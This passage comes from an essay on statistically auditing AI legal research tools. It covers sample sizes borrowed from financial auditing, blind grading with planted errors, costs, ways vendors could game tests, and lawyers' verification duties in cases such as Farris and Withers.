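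The guide also has tables for planning a sample. *test aicpa appendix a* (2023), a software script that reproduces one of them, includes sample sizes of 59, 93, 124, 153 and 181 items for a 5% tolerable rate. The sample size rises with the deviation rate the auditor expects to find. An auditor who expects 2% would use 181 items, because 2% of 181 is 3.6, which is within the four deviations allowed. As the expected rate approaches the tolerable rate, the sample grows to 1,348 items.

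In practice, auditors often choose the smallest samples. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large international firms. They typically planned for no deviations, and their stated settings implied samples of 22 to 59 items. HUD OIG (2011), the watchdog for the US housing department, likewise tells its auditors to expect no exceptions and treats a single one as a sign of noncompliance.

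Small samples suit auditors better than they would suit a firm buying a research tool. An auditor who fails a sound control usually does more testing and reaches the right conclusion, so the PCAOB treats this mistake as a matter of efficiency. But a vendor could lose customers over a published failure.

Auditors also combine a sample with other evidence. When they check account balances, they might judge that the company's own controls would miss a large misstatement half the time and that their other checks would miss it 30% of the time. They can then accept a 33% risk that the sample misses it too, because 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 5%. For this reason, the PCAOB warns that risk levels from other fields do not necessarily suit auditing. Audit risk levels do not necessarily suit other fields either, so a firm with no other evidence about a research tool should not copy a sample of 22.

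### Grading without knowing who wrote the answer

A larger sample does not help if graders overlook errors. PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and notes that an auditor could examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement. (A revised paragraph on it takes effect on 15 December 2026.)

The firm can measure how often graders miss serious errors by copying 60 of the tool's answers and planting one in each copy, such as a reversed holding. No grader should see both versions of an answer. Suppose graders catch 54 of the 60 planted errors, or 90%. A measured error rate of 5% would then correspond to a true rate of about 5.6%. With six misses in 60, McGraw Hill's table gives an upper limit of 18.8% for the miss rate, so the true error rate could be about 6.2%. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as the tool's own.

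The firm adds 60 answers that its lawyers wrote to questions from the sample, formatted like the tool's. Grossman and Cormack suggested a similar comparison for document review, but nobody had yet tried it. Two equally qualified teams would review the same sample. One team's decisions would serve as the answer key, and the other team's score would show how well careful people do against it. An original review that scored at least as well would be as good as having people read everything.

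Sixty answers from the firm's lawyers are too few to show that the tool matches them. If graders found serious errors in two of the 60, the upper limit on the lawyers' error rate would be 10.2%. But the lawyers' answers can still expose a bad grading scheme. If graders failed 15 of them, the definition of a serious error would probably be too strict. Graders should also guess whether the tool or a lawyer wrote each answer. If they are nearly always right, the grading was not really blind.

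The protocol can take one rule from the auditing standard, under which auditors should usually count an item they cannot examine as a deviation. If graders cannot obtain a source that an answer relies on, they should count the answer as a serious error. Otherwise, citing material nobody can find could improve a tool's score.

### Omissions and the results for each task

Auditors looking for missing sales have the same difficulty as lawyers looking for missing cases. The PCAOB explains that sampling recorded entries cannot reveal items the company left out of its books. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment was recorded as a sale. Similarly, the firm starts from the essential authorities in the reference answer and checks whether the tool's answer includes each one or an interchangeable authority.

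Suppose the firm wants to show that fewer than 10% of answers omit an essential authority. If it grades 181 answers, at most 11 can omit one. This limit is separate from the limit on serious errors. If an omission makes the answer wrong, graders also record a serious error.

The results might look like this:

| Task | Serious errors in 181 | Upper bound | Essential authority missing in 181 | Upper bound | Result |
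|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in one state | 2 | 3.4% | 6 | 6.4% | Pass |
| Comparison of states | 7 | 7.1% | 15 | 12.5% | Fail |
| Whether a decision is still good law | 4 | 4.99% | 9 | 8.5% | Pass |

The overall rate of serious errors, weighted by the number of answers in each task, is about 2%. A firm that published only this figure would hide the tool's weakness at comparing states.

The tool's true error rate may well be under the 5% limit even though it failed on that task. It made seven errors in 181 answers, or 3.9%, but that sample is too small to show that the true rate is under 5%. According to the accountants' planning table, a firm that expected a rate of 4% would need 1,348 answers.

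Separate tasks also change the two risks. If the firm approves each task on its own result, it has three chances to approve a bad one, and the chance of at least one wrong approval could be as high as 14%. If it buys the tool only when all three tasks pass, the chance of buying a tool that is over the limit on any task stays at 5%. But a tool with a true rate of 2% on every task would then pass all three serious-error tests only 35% of the time. Using 311 answers per task would raise that to 73%.

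The firm must also read the errors. PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their number, and Grossman and Cormack regard a document review as deficient if it systematically leaves out an important kind of document, whatever its recall. If all four errors about whether a decision is still good law involved one state's tax tribunal, the task would still pass, but the firm should tell its lawyers not to use the tool for that tribunal. It must not remove those four errors and report an error rate of zero for everything else, because it would have chosen the exception after seeing the results.

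### What comes from the courts and what is new

| Part of the protocol | Closest precedent | What had to be invented |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and tasks | The *Broiler Chicken* order made each party name its software and vendor | A version record, a list of approved tasks and an expiry date |
| Population | The documents collected for one lawsuit | Treating one quarter's answers as the collection |
| Error definition | A single standard of responsiveness | Grades of error and a reference answer for each question |
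| Pass rule | The tolerable rate in financial auditing | A limit for each legal task |
| Blind grading | A mixed sample and an expert who does not know which group a document came from | Planted errors and answers by lawyers |
| Omissions | A sample of unread documents | A list of essential authorities for each question |
| Disclosure | A table of every decision and copies of the missed documents | Removing client details |

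The fixed pass rule departs furthest from the court protocols. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck refused to say in advance how many missed documents would be too many, and under the *Broiler Chicken* order a recall estimate did not settle whether the review was adequate. Both courts could wait because they would later examine the missed documents and decide. A firm testing a research tool has no judge, so if it sets no limit beforehand, anyone who wants to keep the tool can find a reason to excuse each error.

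### What the audit would cost

The costliest part is researching the questions again. With three hours for each question and 20 minutes for each grading, the work comes to well over a lawyer's year:

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 543 at three hours each | 1,629 |
| Lawyers' answers for comparison | 60 at three hours each | 180 |
| Planted errors | 60 at 20 minutes each | 20 |
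| Grading | 663 answers, two graders, 20 minutes each | 442 |
| Third opinions | 100 disagreements and 50 agreed passes, 30 minutes each | 75 |
| **Total** | | **2,346** |

The number of disagreements is an estimate based on the 2024 study of Lexis and Westlaw, in which graders differed on 15% of answers. The total is about 40 times the 60 hours a *Broiler Chicken* sample takes.

That may be too much for one firm. If the tool saves half an hour on each of the 5,000 questions, it saves 2,500 hours a quarter, and the audit would take nearly that many. The Future Society/IEEE advise lawyers to skip a keyword filter when testing it costs more than it saves. By the same reasoning, a firm that uses a tool lightly would do better to check each answer carefully than to audit a sample.

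A smaller audit adds risk and saves less time than one might expect. Under the same assumptions, auditing 59 answers per task takes about 980 hours, but a tool with a true rate of 2% on each task would pass the serious-error tests for all three tasks only 3% of the time. Auditing a single task with 181 answers takes about 990 hours and leaves the vendor's risk at 30%. To meet a stricter standard, showing a rate under 1% while still allowing four errors, the firm would need 913 answers per task and more than 10,000 hours.

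The firm can also stop grading a task at the fifth serious error, since the tool has then failed regardless of the remaining answers. If the true rate of serious errors were 10%, the fifth would appear after about 50 answers on average. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari accept early-stopping rules if the auditor fixes them and establishes that they are valid before seeing any verdicts. Stopping early saves the most work only if the firm writes the reference answers as it goes, not all at the start.

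Several firms could share the cost of the reference answers by testing several tools on the same questions. But the firms would have to submit those questions just for the test, which makes cheating easier.

### How someone could game the test

A vendor that knows the test questions in advance can correct its tool's answers to them. Grossman and Cormack noted that most e-discovery vendors demonstrated their products on some version of the same documents, the Enron emails, and warned buyers not to rely on scripted searches. Even partial knowledge of the questions would make a legal research test misleading. If a tool has a true error rate of 8% and its vendor has corrected the answers to half of the 181 questions, its chance of passing rises from about 0.1% to about 14%. A shared set of questions should therefore stay secret until the test, and nobody should use it again to certify a tool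 whose vendor has seen it.

A vendor could also treat test questions differently without knowing them in advance, because several hundred questions from an evaluator's account in one afternoon are easy to recognise. The vendor could send them to a more capable model or let the system search for longer than it does for paying customers. Evaluators can make the test harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and spreading the questions over several weeks.

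Sampling past answers is a stronger defence, because the tool has already answered every question by the time anyone draws the sample. The vendor could still give better service to a whole firm if it knew that the firm ran audits. The firm could check for this by asking the tool the same 181 questions again through an account that the vendor doesn't associate with the firm. But this check is weak. If the error rate were 2% on the firm's account and 6% on the other, graders would find about 4 errors on the first and 11 on the second. Even if the service were equally good on both accounts, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten.

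The simplest way for a vendor to get an undeserved pass is to run the test privately several times and publish only the success. To prevent this, the vendor should agree on the number of attempts in advance, register each test before it starts, and publish every result. If two attempts are allowed, each needs a stricter limit to keep the combined risk of an undeserved pass at 5%. A test with four errors would then need 202 answers to pass, instead of 181.

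Extending a failed sample is a less obvious form of the same practice. Two of the audit firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed openly let their staff double a sample after finding a deviation and accept the control if the added items contain no more. With an initial sample of 59 and a true deviation rate of 5%, this raises the chance of wrongly accepting the control from 4.8% to 5.6% if the auditor extends only after a single deviation, and to 9.5% if the auditor extends after any number of deviations. Another firm typically does not extend its samples because its staff would probably find more deviations.

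## What would a measured error rate change for lawyers, vendors and courts?

A tool that passes a well-designed test can still give a wrong answer, and the lawyer who files that answer is responsible for it. The effect of a measured error rate would therefore depend on what the rules already require of lawyers.

### What lawyers have to do now

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its ethics advice on generative AI (GAI). The ABA tells lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations and to verify its output. According to a passage that Williams quotes, how much they should check depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task that it performs". A tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's "prior experience" with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results.

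One of the opinion's examples comes close to sampling. A lawyer who has AI summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all after testing the tool on a smaller subset and finding the summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't say how large the subset should be. If the lawyer checks 20 contracts at random and finds no mistakes, up to 14% of the summaries could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Getting that figure under 5% takes a random sample of 59 with no mistakes.

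National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes this part of the opinion, which the Mississippi Bar has copied into its own. The article argues that past experience is a poor reason to check less, because the tools keep changing and the ABA calls them "a rapidly moving target". The statistics support this criticism. A lawyer who has checked 40 answers and found no errors can rule out only error rates above about 7%, and most lawyers who say a tool has never let them down have not checked every answer. But the article accepts that a recent test on the actual documents and workflow may support a limited first pass through contracts. It mainly objects to informal and outdated evidence, which an audit with a recorded date would replace.

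New York's rule took effect on 1 June 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets a policy that lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it. Individual courts may adopt their own rules, and the order encourages those that do to use its model. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI must "carefully review the paper" and make sure it contains no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they did this review and that the paper contains no such material.

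Neither the policy nor the model rule mentions an error rate, and the specific ban covers only fabrication. If a court paper misreads a real case, the court has to turn to older duties, such as the ban on frivolous arguments. The fabrication ban doesn't cover authorities that the paper leaves out, either. A bill in the state legislature would go further on disclosure. It would require a separate affidavit disclosing the use of generative AI and certifying that a human had verified the content, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* Courts would have more documentation that checking took place, but no evidence of how well it works.

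In federal civil cases, whoever signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as the signer knows after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi wrote in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026) that courts apply an objective standard as of the moment of signing. So a lawyer's good faith is not enough to avoid a penalty.

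### One invented case in a brief

Williams's third objection to borrowing from document review was that some missed documents are acceptable in discovery, but a single invented case in a filed brief is a breach regardless of the tool's average error rate.

A low rate of invented citations can still leave many briefs with at least one invented case. Suppose a tool invents 1% of its citations and each brief has 30. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 citations are real is 0.99^30, or 74%, so about 26% of briefs would contain at least one invented case. That share would be lower if the errors clustered in the same briefs.

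| Share of citations invented | Nobody checks | Checking catches 90% | Checking catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 26% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The table shows the chance that a brief with 30 citations reaches the court with at least one invented case. Using a tool that makes a tenth as many errors lowers that chance as much as adding a check that catches 90% of the errors.

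For an unchecked filing with 30 citations to have less than a 1% chance of containing an invented case, the tool could invent no more than about one citation in 3,000. To show that rate at 95% confidence, an auditor would need a random sample of about 8,900 citations with none invented. Looking up the 30 cases is much easier, so no realistic audit could justify skipping the check for invented cases.

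But the objection overstates the difference between the two settings. Francis, the special master in the chemicals case, derived the duty to validate a document search from the requirement of a reasonable inquiry, which Rule 11 also imposes. The settings differ in how much a person can reasonably do. Courts tolerate some misses in a document search because nobody can read three million emails. But a lawyer can open 30 cited cases, so citing one that doesn't exist proves that the lawyer never read it.

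A lawyer can still miss some errors when reading, though, such as a plausible misstatement of a holding or a missing authority. For these errors, reasonable inquiry is a matter of degree, and it helps to know how often the tool makes them. The objection is therefore weakest for these errors, which are also the ones where measurement would help most.

### What courts did when checking failed

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a brief filed in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, misused real cases. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky, was challenging a drug defendant's sentence. A member of his staff uploaded trial court documents to Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft that Howe then worked on for six hours. The file he submitted was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results", which made the judges suspicious.

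The judges found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld the increase. In another case the brief cited, the court had ruled for the defendant on a point unrelated to Farris's appeal. A search for invented cases would have missed these errors because the sources were genuine. The judges held that citing genuine sources did not absolve Howe. They refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. A new lawyer had to file new briefs, which delayed the appeal.

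The judges cited the study by Magesh and colleagues as a warning that tools from trusted legal companies can also be inaccurate, but they did not ask how often CoCounsel makes mistakes. A published error rate has therefore already counted against the lawyer in court, as evidence of a risk he should have known about. A low rate would probably not have helped him, since the judges wrote that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use".

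In *Withers*, a dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides cited cases that don't exist. The lawyer for Withers had drafted her brief with a program called First Drafts. She told the judge that she hadn't known AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. Two months after the hearing, she filed two more documents in a bankruptcy court, both citing invented authorities.

The city's lead lawyer had used research software built for the jurisdictions where her Texas firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. The judge found that she knew this and acted in bad faith by using it anyway. An error rate measured on Texas questions would also have been useless to her, which is a practical reason for a certificate to name the jurisdictions it covers. She at first argued that she had not broken Rule 11 because her statements of law were correct. The judge, quoting another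 court, called their correctness a "stroke of pure luck" and gave her no credit for it.

The judge fined the two lead lawyers $3,500 and $2,500 and barred them from appearing in her court for two years. Two local lawyers had let their names go on filings they hadn't read. She fined them $1,000 each and disqualified them. Their clients had 60 days to find new lawyers.

Williams uses *Withers* to show that procedure cannot replace evidence. The Texas firm's written policy required its lawyers to verify the software's output but did not specify how much verification the tool and task needed. The example is weak because the lawyer did no checking at all, so a more exact policy would probably have changed nothing. *Farris* supports him better, because Howe spent six hours working on the draft and still missed the errors. Someone who knew that the tool often misstated holdings might have spent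 part of that time reading the cases.

### What a rate can guide

A measured error rate can help a firm choose a tool and decide where its lawyers should focus their checking, but it doesn't excuse any error that reaches a court. In the proposed protocol's invented results, the tool left out an essential authority more than twice as often when it compared states as when it answered about one state. The firm's lawyers should open every cited case in both kinds of answer, but if they have time to do fresh research for only some answers, they should start with the comparisons.

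Williams lists what a lawyer can do when full checking takes a lot of work: turn down the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts that are easy to check, redo the work, or check what is practical and accept the remaining risk. Without a measured error rate, the lawyer has to guess which option is sensible. Partial checking is easier to defend for an internal summary than for a brief.

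A serious drawback is that a good score may make people careless. Suppose one tool gets 5% of its citations wrong, and lawyers who distrust it catch 95% of those errors, leaving 0.25% of citations wrong. Another tool gets only 1% wrong, but lawyers who trust its certificate catch just 70% of the errors. That leaves 0.3% wrong, so slightly more errors would reach court with the more accurate tool.

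The firm therefore needs to measure its lawyers as well as the tool. Williams points out that researchers have spent decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics measuring how often people accept a machine's correct output and how often they catch its errors. A firm could do the same by planting errors in internal drafts, as the protocol does with graders, and removing them before anything is filed.

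A measured error rate could also affect how a judge sees a lawyer's conduct. A lawyer would have a better claim to have made a reasonable inquiry if they chose a tool that had passed a test for the task, read every cited case and still missed a subtle misstatement. A lawyer who relied on a tool they knew had failed the test would look much like the one who used Texas software for Mississippi law. No court in these cases has yet ruled on either situation, but *Farris* suggests that courts will hear arguments about knowing reliance on a failed tool first.

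### The error rates that New York asks for

Williams examined ten documents or groups of documents that govern or advise lawyers and judges in New York, including court rules, bar association reports and training materials. Several ask for error rates:

- A training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable.
- A guide for legal aid organisations, in a state bar report, tells them to set baselines and measures of success that include error rates.
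- Court technology experts, in the same report, advise courts to look for independent tests or conduct their own.

He found that nobody supplies the figures. The state bar's AI committee acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were not available, but still told lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy. The documents prescribe training, written policies, small private trials and human review in place of that evidence.

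The finding is persuasive, but it comes from one state, and the requests for numbers appear more in guidance and training than in binding rules. The model rule calls only for lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations. That is hard to do without some idea of how often the tool fails, but this is Williams's inference and isn't in the rule's text.

His point about who has to do the work is stronger. The smallest audit in the protocol covers 59 answers at three hours of research each, so it takes 177 hours before grading begins, more than most legal aid offices could spare. People who represent themselves have the same duties as lawyers when they sign court filings, but they usually lack both the training to judge a holding and the means to run a test. A shared, published error rate would help both groups choose a tool, but they would still need to check its answers.

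### Who could issue a certificate?

Grossman and Cormack say that, ideally, a recognised body would certify both document review tools and the protocols for validating their results. They found no body that did so, and all the bodies that might certify legal research tools have drawbacks.

Vendors know their products best, but they also have the most to gain from a passing result. Independent evaluators such as Vals AI have the skills, but Vals tests a product only if the vendor agrees. Bar associations write guidance but don't run testing labs. The New York courts already approve AI tools for their own judges and staff, but Williams explains that approval means a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. The courts' advisory committee on AI is made up of judges, administrators, lawyers and academics who serve part-time, and Williams considers that structure suited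 to issuing guidance but not to producing evidence.

Courts also have reason to want measured error rates, because judges use AI themselves. Williams cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% reported using at least one AI tool in their work and 30% reported using AI for legal research.

Document review offers a partial precedent. From 2006 to 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the TREC Legal Track, which published results but certified nothing. Vendors used those results to promote other products, so a certificate for a research tool should name the exact product and version.

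Vendors could pay independent laboratories to test their products, much as companies pay their own financial auditors. The PCAOB regulates those auditors, and a public body could oversee the laboratories by keeping the test questions and setting the pass rules. The laboratories would still have a motive to please the vendors, so the public body would need to regrade some of their work.

### What vendors promise, and what they let others test

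Without a measured error rate, buyers have had to rely on advertising. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reproduces a 2023 statement by Casetext, which created CoCounsel, that the product "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters bought Casetext that August. The three false quotations in *Farris* show that a lawyer in 2026 could learn little from that statement. They came from a later version of CoCounsel, so they don't prove that the statement was wrong when Casetext made it.

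LexisNexis's narrower promise, that linked citations are hallucination-free, would have been no safeguard here, because the authorities behind Howe's false quotations were real.

With a measured error rate, a vendor could make a claim that others can check, such as "fewer than 5% of answers about a single state's law contained a serious error, at 95% confidence, in version 4, tested in May". This would sound less impressive than a claim of "100%", which no sample can support.

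Outsiders can check such a claim only if they have access to the tool, which Thomson Reuters at first refused for the 2024 study. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish benchmark results. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published tests in the early 1980s showed Oracle's database performing badly. A law firm bound by such a clause could test a tool for its own use but could not publish the results for other firms.

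A buyer has the most influence before signing. It can ask for the right to test the product and publish the results, and for notice of every product change.

Even with those rights, a customer usually sees only the tool's output. Williams argues that outside tests therefore give a lower bound on the true failure rate. This is right for omissions nobody has looked for, but not for errors a grader can recognise in the answer or its sources. If the graders are accurate, a random sample of answers is as likely to overestimate the rate of those errors as to underestimate it.

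### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

One proposed federal rule could have made courts ask for error rates directly. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's methods to be reliable. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors a judge may consider. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the American law firm Proskauer, explains that draft Rule 707 would apply the same test when a party offers a machine's output as evidence without a supporting expert. An example is an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

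Draft Rule 707 has little to do with legal research tools, because a brief is argument rather than evidence. New York's rule makes the same distinction by excluding evidence from the papers it covers. Proskauer suggests that Rule 707 would also apply to AI-assisted discovery tools. That seems doubtful for software that only selects documents, since Peck held in *Da Silva Moore* that the standard for expert evidence doesn't govern how a party searches its files. The rule could matter if a party offered a chatbot's calculation as proof, as the expert in *Matter of Weber* did, although he was there to testify about it.

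The rule is not close to adoption either. During the public comment period, which ended in February 2026, critics objected that the draft could cover routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts it would require. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. In May the advisory committee decided not to advance the draft, and in June the committee above it sent the draft back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials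 are slowly moving toward shelving the project.
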